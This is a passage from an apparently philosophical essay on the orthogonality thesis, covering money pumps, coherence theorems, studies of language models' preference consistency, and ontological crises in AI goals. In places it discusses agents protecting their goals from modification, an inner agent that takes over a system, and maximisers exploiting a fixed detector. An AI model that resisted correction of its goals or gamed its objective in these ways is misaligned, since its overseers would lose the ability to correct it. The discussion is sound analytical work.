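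A defender of orthogonality might reply that the theorem works for any utility function, so an ideally rational agent can want anything. Taylor accepts this as an argument against the view that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal. But the argument assumes an agent is already ideally rational, so it doesn't show which goals agents of ordinary ability can have.

The argument about weak agents has exceptions. The table-reading program in section 2 had almost no intelligence, yet it ranked all 1,048,576 outcomes without circles. A bad chess program can also have a perfectly consistent final goal, with a win worth 1, a draw worth a half and a loss worth nothing. It may misjudge positions so badly that it prefers position P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. But those preferences are about means, and a better program would have the same final goal without the circle.

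Taylor's point is more persuasive for agents like humans, who have no separate component that specifies their goals. If someone's preferences among careers are circular, it may be unclear whether that person is confused about the means to a consistent goal or has no consistent goal. In the second case, thinking harder would change what the person wants, so their intelligence and goals would not be independent.

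### Avoiding exploitation without being consistent

The claim about strong agents depends on whether inconsistent preferences lead to losses. An agent can avoid the simple money pump through foresight alone. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trader will leave after any refusal. It can predict that if it held B, it would accept the last offer and end up with A and 97 coins. So when it holds C and the trader offers B, it is choosing between C with 99 coins and A with 97. It prefers C to A, so it refuses and ends up with C and 99 coins, which it prefers to the A and 100 coins it started with.

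In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four conditions. These arguments are meant to work even against agents that know every offer in advance. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if an agent's preferences are incomplete.

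Thornley argues that completeness is a real constraint, even though an agent offered two things has to do something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

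In a money pump for completeness, suppose you have an egg and a dollar. Somebody offers you an album in exchange for both, and since you don't prefer either option, you might accept. Then somebody offers to give you back the egg in exchange for the album, and you might accept that too. You now have the egg without the dollar, which you consider worse than having both.

You can avoid this by never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with a dollar, so you now refuse the egg without one. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later offers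 and choices. If the policy ruled out the better of two remaining options, the worse one would also be worse than something the agent had turned down. The agent would have foreseen this and avoided that position.

Because of the proviso about transitivity, Thornley's defence works much better for an agent with gaps in its preferences than for one whose preferences go in circles. If the agent in the money pump adopted the same policy, it would swap A for C and then refuse B, because it prefers A to B and has already turned A down. It would be safe with C and 99 coins, but it would have acted against its own preference for B over C.

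Thornley mainly disputes the claim that mathematicians have proved that an agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely and sets out to prove that it is false in general. So if highly intelligent agents must maximise expected utility, it must be for some reason other than these theorems.

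Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to losses. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookie who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar. This is called a Dutch book, and Bostrom doesn't think the risk of one gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookies, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose and saves the effort of checking. If such a bookie turned up once in a thousand decisions, the agent would lose an average of 0.02 cents per decision, so checking its beliefs would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

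These replies weaken the proposed limit without removing it. An intelligent agent might keep many inconsistencies that seldom matter, but it would have good reason to address one that was draining its resources.

### How finely should we describe outcomes?

Whether preferences are inconsistent also depends on how we describe what the agent is choosing. The agent in the money pump might enjoy swapping things. In that case, although it ends up with the item it started with, it has paid three coins for three swaps it enjoyed. If we count the swaps as part of the outcome, its preferences are consistent.

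We can describe any behaviour as maximising a utility function by assigning a utility of 1 to the exact history of everything the agent does in its life and 0 to every other history. Even an agent that spends its life walking into walls maximises its utility in this sense. Requiring consistency therefore rules out no behaviour unless we decide in advance which differences between outcomes count.

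This matters for Thornley's egg owner too. Somebody who refuses the egg because they once gave up the egg and a dollar may choose differently from somebody who has the same album but never owned the egg. We may be able to describe the policy as maximising something, but only if outcomes include what the agent has given up in the past as well as what it has now.

A utility function that only records what an agent has done can't predict what it will do next. A more demanding test is whether preferences inferred from one set of choices predict the agent's choices in new cases. Researchers have tried this test on language models, as described below.

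### Do circular preferences refute the thesis?

In the comments on Arbital's article, defenders of the thesis told a sceptic that circular preferences don't count as goals. The sceptic replied that a very intelligent agent might turn out to be unable to have other kinds of goals as well. The sceptic thinks the thesis is probably false if it covers every goal we can't yet rule out, and true by definition if it covers only the goals that powerful agents can have.

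Yudkowsky answers that nothing important depends on circular preferences. If we restrict the thesis to agents without them, a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI should both still be possible. Every argument he knows of that relies on orthogonality would still work.

The sceptic replies that circular preferences were only an example. One argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is so vast that it must contain minds with almost any goal. The sceptic points out that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet none has two different prime factorisations, and says there might similarly be theorems showing that enough intelligence rules out certain goals. Yudkowsky agrees that the vastness of the space doesn't settle the matter, and says the later arguments, such as the one about Gandhi's pill, are stronger. The sceptic objects that Gandhi's refusal shows only that agents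 will try to keep their goals, and that an agent might limit its own power by keeping its circular preferences.

The agent in the money pump illustrates the sceptic's last point. Suppose it can rewrite itself to settle permanently on one of the three items. Settling on A with its 100 coins is better than trading round the circle and ending up with A and 97 coins. But it would rather settle on C than on A, on B than on C, and on A than on B. It has a reason to repair itself, but it prefers some other repair to each one it could make, so it will stay as it is if it keeps looking for the best one.

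Yudkowsky is right about what matters in practice, and the sceptic is right that a large number of possible minds is weak evidence that any particular kind exists. But the restricted thesis isn't true by definition, because we can define the goals it covers as those that score outcomes consistently, without mentioning intelligence. That leaves open whether an intelligent agent could have any of them, and a theorem of the kind the sceptic imagines could still show that it couldn't.

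### Consistent goals can still be strange

Consistency places almost no limits on what an agent can want. An agent that minimises paperclips is as consistent as one that maximises them, because its utilities are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

On any given day, Parfit's man from section 1, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, can have preferences about the future that satisfy all four conditions. We can score each possible future by adding up the pain on every day except future Tuesdays and making the total negative. An agony of 10 units next Tuesday then scores 0, and an ache of 1 unit on Wednesday scores −1. He prefers the agony, and he can weigh gambles between the two as consistently as anyone else.

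Parfit's man has less consistent preferences over time, because he cares about Tuesday's pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. Suppose that on Monday he is due to have the ache on Wednesday. He pays a coin to have the agony on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning he prefers the ache and pays another coin to change back. He is again due to have the ache on Wednesday, but he has lost two coins.

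If he plans well, he will see this coming and make an arrangement on Monday that he can't undo. If he can also edit his own mind, he has the usual reason to protect his present goal, so on Monday he might remove his concern for Tuesday's pain altogether. He would then be consistent from one day to the next, and he would care even less about Tuesdays than he did before. So making an agent more consistent doesn't necessarily make its goals more sensible. (Section 7 discusses whether his preference might be irrational in a moral sense.)

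### Do language models' preferences become more consistent?

Language models provide some evidence about Taylor's correlation, since developers release them in many sizes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

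They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer differently each time, its utility for an outcome x is a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more the model behaves as though it has a single underlying ranking.

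The predictions improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences like those in the money pump. An agent that chose by flipping coins would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

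These are only answers to questionnaires, whereas a goal has to affect what an agent does (section 2). Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many possible answers, but the utilities still don't explain a large share of the choices.

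Even leading models sometimes picked option "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way to express indifference when a model has to choose, and their utilities fitted the data much better on that assumption. But a model with a preferential gap might behave the same way. To tell the two apart, we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choice changed.

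Larger models were not more consistent in every respect. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and found that larger models' choices more closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices do. Suppose a model divides a sum by 1 plus 0.1 for each month of delay. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which is worth only $682 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in six years, worth $183 to it, to $1,000 in five years, worth $143. If it applied the same curve again five years later, it would change its mind and prefer the $1,000, much as Parfit's man changes his mind on Tuesday.

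The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, but their study can't separate this explanation from the possibility that intelligence leads agents towards particular goals. They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, while the share of open-ended answers that maximised its utility fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. So they could change much of what the model preferred without greatly changing how often it acted on its preferences.

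Nor were the consistent preferences especially good ones. By their calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### A harder test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that these preferences were as consistent as they looked. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by changing one feature, such as the severity of a recession. They kept the 100 sets that passed their checks and compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement.

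A model passed on a given ladder and statement if its chance of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Pass rates averaged 59.5 per cent across 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1 per cent for a model with no training beyond predicting text to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain their failures.

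Model size made no clear difference. With reasoning turned off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, though turning it on lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. They note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

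The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A model fails a seven-step ladder if it slips at any of the six transitions between steps. If slips were independent and equally likely at each transition, a chance of about 8 per cent per transition would produce the average pass rate. Even a fall from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a slip, though it doesn't create a circle of preferences. Neighbouring versions of an outcome are also hard to tell apart, whereas three random outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list might be a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid impact. The models seem to rank very different outcomes fairly reliably, but not similar ones. If so, a trader could still exploit them through repeated trades between slightly different outcomes.

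The ladders cast doubt on Taylor's correlation as a simple trend, since some small models did about as well as much more capable ones. But they don't test whether an agent far more intelligent than these models could still have badly inconsistent preferences.

### Are more capable models' mistakes more systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. If a capable model fails, it might consistently pursue the wrong goal or it might do something different every time. They split a model's error into two parts,

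error = bias² + variance

where bias is how far its typical answer is from the right one and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. What they call error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. For example, suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Its average answer is 3, so its squared bias is 9. Its variance is 4, and its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 31 per cent. A model that always answered 3 would score zero.

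Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic than those of smaller ones on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. They infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

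*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle this conclusion. It focuses on the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reasoned about them. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

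*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. Discussing that critique, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had confused people and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The author also accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent, but defended the measurements as a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

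The measure doesn't show whether a model's preferences are consistent. A weak chess program whose final goal is always to win would still have high error-incoherence if it blundered differently in every game. The same author expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of whatever their training rewarded, and thinks the study is about the failures that remain. On that view, a model could get better at pursuing a stable goal even as its remaining mistakes became more random.

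## Can a goal survive a change in how the agent understands the world?

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose track of what it wants by learning something. Its goal is about things in its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Learning can replace that ontology with one that doesn't contain those things. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), called this an ontological crisis and pointed out that the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

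Suppose somebody in 1750 builds an intelligent machine whose only goal is to maximize the amount of phlogiston in the world. Many chemists of the time believed that phlogiston was a substance things gave off when they burned, and that charcoal was full of it. So the machine stockpiles charcoal. Then it works out that burning is a reaction with oxygen and that there is no phlogiston.

If the machine becomes certain that phlogiston doesn't exist, every outcome scores zero, as with the contradictory goal about apples in section 2. But a careful reasoner would probably keep a little doubt. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the old chemists were right, in which case a big stockpile would contain 1,000 units of phlogiston and a small one 10. The big stockpile is then worth an expected 0.001 units and the small one 0.00001. Nothing else matters to the machine, so it still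 prefers the big stockpile. In a sense, its goal has survived, and it might carry on exactly as before even though it is nearly sure there is no phlogiston.

The paperclip maximiser has a milder problem, because paperclips do exist. But "paperclip" is a rough category for office supplies, and the maximiser has to decide whether it includes a bent wire too small to see, which nobody has had to decide before. If an ordinary paperclip weighs a gram and one weighing a millionth of a gram also counts, the maximiser can make a million times as many from the same steel. A maximiser always prefers the smallest or easiest thing to make that counts, so it will favour borderline cases, where the original idea is least clear.

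An agent could avoid the problem if its goal, like AIXI's, were only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because, as section 1 explained, an agent that wants reward may not want what the reward was meant to track.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc proposes that the agent keep its old utility function and translate the new ontology's states into the old one's. The translation can be a matter of degree. Suppose a state in the new ontology corresponds 70 per cent to an old state worth 10 and 30 per cent to an old state worth 0. The agent gives it the value 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In general,

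U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

where φ(o | s) is how far the new state s corresponds to the old state o, and the sum runs over all the old states.

To find these correspondences, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one back, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, one can translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what happens if the agent moves left, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give the same predictions of what the agent will see. De Blanc adds up the mismatches for every action, in both directions, and uses a computer to search for the translations with the smallest total.

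In his example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end, though there is a weak case for stopping one square short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

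The best translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second square with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square, which had no obvious counterpart, corresponded 50.3 per cent to the old second square and 49.6 per cent to the old third. The right end was therefore still worth 1 and every other square 0, as intuition suggests. If the old second square had been worth 10 and the old third 0, the new middle square would have been worth about 5.

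### Where the method is unsatisfying

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search settled on several different answers, and he reported the best of ten runs. For a more complicated goal, two copies of the same agent might translate it differently and end up wanting different things.

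De Blanc also requires the translation to depend only on a model's structure, not on the names of its states. This is a problem when the agent cares about a difference it can't observe. Suppose the old model has one state with the agent's friend in the room and another with a perfect impostor, and the two look and behave the same whatever the agent does. If the new model has two matching states, a translation that swaps friend and impostor fits exactly as well as the correct one.

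The averaging is questionable too. Suppose an agent's old model divides people into the living, worth 10 each, and the dead, worth 0. The agent then learns about frozen people whom doctors might one day revive. If the best translation treats a frozen person as 70 per cent living and 30 per cent dead, averaging makes that person worth 7. That would be reasonable if 70 per cent were the probability that the person was alive. But the agent may know everything about the person's condition, and then the figure measures only how closely that condition resembles the old category of living people. Nothing in the old goal implies that something 70 per cent like a living person is worth 70 per cent as much.

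The method also produces an answer even when the best available translation is poor. Given the new chemistry, the phlogiston maximiser might find that "able to burn" is the closest match for "rich in phlogiston", and so go on collecting charcoal. Perhaps its builders would have wanted this, but the translation could also have replaced the machine's goal with a new one.

Jessica Taylor, whose consistency argument appeared in section 5, compares the problem to discovering that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways. To line up the two floor plans, you have to stretch one of them. The problem is easy when the new ontology only adds detail to the old one, but new theories in physics haven't usually been like that. De Blanc's method amounts to choosing a measure of the stretching and minimising it. Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than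 something an agent could settle by being rational.

### Tegmark's physics challenge

Theorists expect an intelligent agent to improve its model of the world and also to keep its goals, a tendency called goal-content integrity. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark uses ontological crises to argue that these can conflict. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. He suggests that the same could happen to a goal like maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

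Tegmark adds that a well-defined goal for the whole future would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and it isn't clear that time has an end. He thinks the only goals we could program now and be sure would stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy. We have no reason to believe any of these goals would be good for us. Humans are probably not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI with such a goal could do better by getting rid of us.

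This requires too much of a goal. An agent needs to compare only the outcomes it might bring about, and it can do this with concepts much coarser than particles. Engineers control temperature, which isn't fundamental either. Tegmark's own list of quantities that could probably be defined rigorously includes the fraction of all matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. It is hard to see why "*E. coli*" should be better defined than "paperclip". Both categories have unclear boundaries, and an agent could decide where they lie in either case.

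Tegmark also compares an AI's programmed goal to our genes. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, but once we understood this, we invented contraceptives. An AI that understood itself might come to find its goal banal and look for loopholes. But as Tegmark himself says, people feel loyal to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and sweet food, but never the final goal of maximising their descendants. Contraception is therefore an example of a designer (if evolution counts as one) failing to give an agent the intended goal, not of an intelligent agent rejecting its final goal. That failure is a good reason to worry about how people train AIs, but it is a different problem.

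Tegmark's example of souls is more persuasive, because there the agent really has the goal and discovers that it refers to nothing. Häggström includes the physics challenge among the four mentioned in section 3. He concludes that they are reasons for caution but not conclusive, which seems right for this one. In *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, William Gillis makes the stronger claim that some utility functions don't correspond to anything in our physics and that minds with them won't function. The phlogiston maximiser suggests that they might function to some extent, since it can still understand chemistry and make plans even though its goal refers to nothing real.

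### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

According to Taylor's obliqueness thesis, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. Taylor opposes both the no-extra-cost claim and the view that goals converge as intelligence increases, which Taylor reconstructs from the philosopher Nick Land (see section 8). Taylor thinks agents don't generally divide into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. If they did, we could expect the values to survive any amount of learning.

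Taylor uses ontological crises to argue that an agent's intelligence and its utility function will be correlated. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and a utility function is most naturally stated in terms of some ontology. Taylor suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at around human-level intelligence, and become a less natural category for much more intelligent minds. Physicists haven't yet reconciled quantum theory with relativity, so more changes of ontology probably lie ahead. Taylor knows de Blanc's method but doesn't find it satisfying, and would drop this argument if someone found a satisfying one.

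Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) gives a reason to think the problem is less severe. Ngo argues that even a superintelligence won't describe everything at the level of particles. It will use concepts at many scales, as we do, so "human flourishing" might still be a fairly simple idea for it. This is plausible for paperclips too. People who learn that a paperclip is mostly empty space can still recognize one, and a superintelligence that had to predict how people use paperclips would need the concept too. But its concept might not cover exactly the same objects as ours.

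Taylor also argues that thinking reveals symmetries. For example, some people believe that they would survive only if they kept the same atoms. On reflection, they may notice that swapping two atoms of the same kind, in the same state, leaves everything exactly as it was, so there is no difference for them to care about. Taylor says that people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept such conclusions, and expects a superintelligence to notice many more symmetries than we have.

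Taylor also mentions people who are too cautious about betting. Suppose someone always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she is. If she values money by a utility function on her total wealth, with each extra dollar worth no more than the last, then the value of a dollar must fall by at least an eleventh for every $210 she gains. These falls compound, so no prize can be worth more to her than 2,310 times what a dollar is worth to her now. She should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning a billion. Most people who saw this would conclude that something was wrong with their attitude to small bets.

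These examples show that reflection changes what people say they value, but they don't all show a change in final goals. The person who cared about atoms has learnt that there was never a difference between the two arrangements. The cautious bettor may have misjudged how much $100 mattered to the rest of her life, which would be a mistake about means. Taylor doubts that we can explain every such change as people learning facts while their values stay the same. That doubt is reasonable for humans but less persuasive for an agent with a precise goal, such as a paperclip maximiser, which could notice every symmetry in physics and still want more paperclips.

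### Logical induction

Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which a growing collection of simple programs trades bets on the statements, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical, but Taylor considers it one of the best available models of an agent that thinks for a long time with limited resources.

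Some statements are undecidable, meaning the theorem prover will never prove or disprove them. Two logical inductors can end up with different probabilities for such a statement, even after thinking forever. These opinions look rather like values because more thought doesn't bring them into agreement, but each inductor keeps adjusting them to fit its other opinions as it thinks. It also generally can't tell in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor concludes that an inductor has no separate part that stays unchanged as it thinks.

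We could add a symbol for utility to the inductor's language and have the inductor assign probabilities to statements such as "outcome 1 has a higher utility than outcome 2". Taylor expects these probabilities to become more consistent over time, so the meaning of "utility" would drift as the inductor ran.

The drift depends on leaving the symbol undefined. If "utility" is only a symbol that the inductor has a few beliefs about, nothing except consistency constrains how those beliefs change. If "utility" is instead the output of a particular program that counts the paperclips in a description of the world, the inductor will still revise its estimate of how many paperclips a plan would produce, but these are ordinary changes of belief, because the program stays the same. The question is then whether the program can read the descriptions that a more intelligent agent would use, which is de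 Blanc's problem again. So logical induction is a good model of an agent whose values are partly unformed, as ours may be, but it doesn't show that every agent's values must be like that.

### Trading beliefs for values

Finally, Taylor argues that we can always redescribe an agent's values as beliefs, and the other way round. Suppose an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely and has to choose between actions A and B. We now double the weight it puts on world 1, making the odds two to one, and halve all its utilities there.

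| | Original agent | Altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of world 1, world 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Utility of A in world 1, world 2 | 8, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Utility of B in world 1, world 2 | 4, 7 | 2, 7 |
| Expected utility of A | 5 | 3.33 |
| Expected utility of B | 5.5 | 3.67 |

Both agents choose B. The altered agent's expected utilities are all two-thirds of the original's, so the two will agree about every other choice as well. This works for any number of worlds, because an expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, and multiplying one by some factor and dividing the other by the same factor leaves each product unchanged. Making the probabilities add up to 1 again only rescales the total. Taylor points out that we could even describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about the utility it assigns to each outcome.

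An agent's behaviour therefore fits many combinations of beliefs and values. Hardly anyone thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so Taylor argues we shouldn't expect values to be independent of it either. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency, because someone could reply that only part of an agent's beliefs changes with intelligence, and that the unchanging part is paired with its values.

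The example supports this reply. Suppose both agents see evidence that is three times as likely in world 1 as in world 2. The original agent's odds on world 1 become three to one, and the altered agent's become six to one. A is now worth 6.5 to the original agent and B is worth 4.75, while to the altered agent they are worth about 3.71 and 2.71. Both agents switch to A, and neither has changed its utilities. So an observer can choose freely how to divide the agent into beliefs and values at the start, and can then keep that division as the agent learns. The duality makes it hard to infer an agent's values from its behavior, but it doesn't cause those values to change.

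Taylor also uses the duality against Arbital's example of aliens who pay for paperclips. The example replaces a strange value with a strange belief that paperclips lead to wealth. More intelligence would change people's beliefs about which aliens are honest and what exactly they will pay for. If the comparison holds, the value that the belief stands in for might change in the same way. But if the aliens have published a precise rule and everyone knows that they keep to it, further thought would not change these beliefs.

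### Minds that don't separate their values

For humans, Taylor's picture seems broadly right. Moral arguments change what people say they value and sometimes how they live, and it is often unclear whether someone values altruism for its own sake or as a means to something else. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) gives the example of meeting an old friend. You feel a moment of warmth, but it may fade without drawing you back into how you used to be together. Valuing the friendship involved habits, memories and expectations as well as a feeling, so no single part of the mind contains the value. tsvibt leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could separate its values from the rest.

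*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that effective intelligence has to concentrate on what is relevant, and that to do this, an organism must already have selected the features that mattered in the past for something it valued. An agent with no values would have no reason to notice one thing rather than another. But it doesn't follow that intelligence limits which values an agent can have. A paperclip maximiser could learn that steel prices are relevant to making paperclips and birdsong isn't.

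A machine designed with a separate goal may not stay that way. Taylor points out that a powerful system may search through huge numbers of possible programs, and one of the programs it finds may be an agent with its own goal. If that agent takes over, the utility function that the programmers wrote no longer determines what the system does. This is a serious practical problem, but the failure of one design does not refute the existence claim, which requires only that some design works.

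### Is restating a goal the same as changing it?

How much these arguments matter depends on what we count as a change of goal. The corridor agent seems to have kept its goal, because it makes the same choice as before wherever its old model was right. An agent that started preferring the left end would have changed its goal, even if it called the change a translation. In between are cases that the old goal never covered, where the agent has to add something to the goal.

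Ngo describes a process he calls value systematisation, which often goes beyond translation. An agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. It balances simplicity against keeping what it already cares about, much as a scientist balances simplicity against fitting the data. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin to lie when lying is useful, even in cases the old value clearly covered.

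A commenter on *Value systematization* doubted that an ideal agent would do this. Suppose you want a certain gear to turn once a minute, and you then learn how the whole machine works. Your model of the gear was already accurate, so why would you want anything different? You might use a broader goal as a shortcut when planning, but you would check it against the original goal. Ngo replied that the original goal may be less clear than it looks. If the gear repairs itself by replacing its atoms, it may be hard to say when it stops being the same gear. You might also realise that you actually cared about whichever gear drives the piston.

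The commenter answered that these are either corrections to your model or discoveries about what you already wanted, and that a love of simplicity would have to be very strong to override everything else an agent wants, since "the simplest values are no values". This seems right for agents that already have a precise goal. Ngo's account fits agents with many vague and conflicting values, which still have to act when those values don't determine what to do. He also notes that people seldom feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food, and thinks AIs may systematise less than people do. Systematisation comes from caring about simplicity as well as from intelligence, so an agent that didn't care about simplicity could be just as intelligent and keep its untidy values.

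Two agents can extend the same goal differently without either making a mistake. Imagine two paperclip maximisers that agree about every paperclip ever made. When they learn to build with single atoms, one decides that a paperclip must be able to hold paper and the other doesn't. The second then makes invisible specks that the first doesn't count as paperclips. Their shared goal didn't settle this question, so there is no good answer to which agent has kept it. In such cases, a goal survives a change of ontology only in the sense that the agent extends it to things it didn't cover, as a court does when it first applies a law to something its drafters never considered.

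### Could an agent hold on to its old categories?

An agent that expects to learn new physics has the usual reason to protect its goal, so it might prepare before upgrading its model of the world. De Blanc suggests that programmers could similarly state the goal in one ontology they understand and have it translated into a family of others before switching the agent on.

The agent could also keep its old way of recognising things. Suppose a paperclip maximiser stores a fixed copy of the program it uses today to tell paperclips from other objects. Later, it uses its best physics to predict what will happen and what the stored program would output in response. However strange the physics becomes, the program still returns a number, so the agent always has something to maximise.

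An agent that maximises the output of a fixed paperclip detector may not maximise paperclips. A program that can recognise every paperclip in an office may also respond to a patch of scratched metal that looks nothing like one to us, and an agent that searches for whatever scores highest is likely to find such things. This would be a bad result for a designer who wanted paperclips, but it is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because an intelligent agent would still be pursuing a fixed and pointless goal. Similarly, a machine with a frozen phlogiston detector could have indefinitely pursued whatever feature of burning the detector actually responded to.

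The arrangement does take resources. The agent has to store the old program and convert each prediction into a form that the program can read, which an agent whose goal was already stated in terms of energy or entropy wouldn't need to do. (Whether an agent with rivals could afford this is a question for section 8.)

### Which form of the thesis does this threaten?

A correlation between intelligence and goals doesn't contradict the existence claim, which is only about what is possible. Taylor says the argument from ontology contradicts the no-extra-cost claim, and might also contradict the existence claim if some values are incompatible with any realistic ontology. The goals of increasing phlogiston and sending souls to heaven may be examples, though even these could guide an agent that saw a small chance that phlogiston or souls exist. Goals about things that do exist, such as paperclips,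 seem to avoid this problem.

It is less clear that the claim of no extra difficulty fails. In Arbital's comparison, a mind that makes paperclips for pay also has to decide whether an invisible speck is a paperclip and connect the word with its latest physics. So most of the difficulty of translating the goal into a new understanding of the world belongs to the goal itself and isn't extra for an agent that wants it.

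One possible difference is that the hired mind can ask its client for a ruling, while the agent with the goal has to settle the matter itself and then make sure that its later versions don't reopen the question. Any special difficulty in doing this would count against the claim, but an arbitrary decision may take very little effort. For example, a paperclip maximiser could decide that anything under a tenth of a gram doesn't count, and write this down once.

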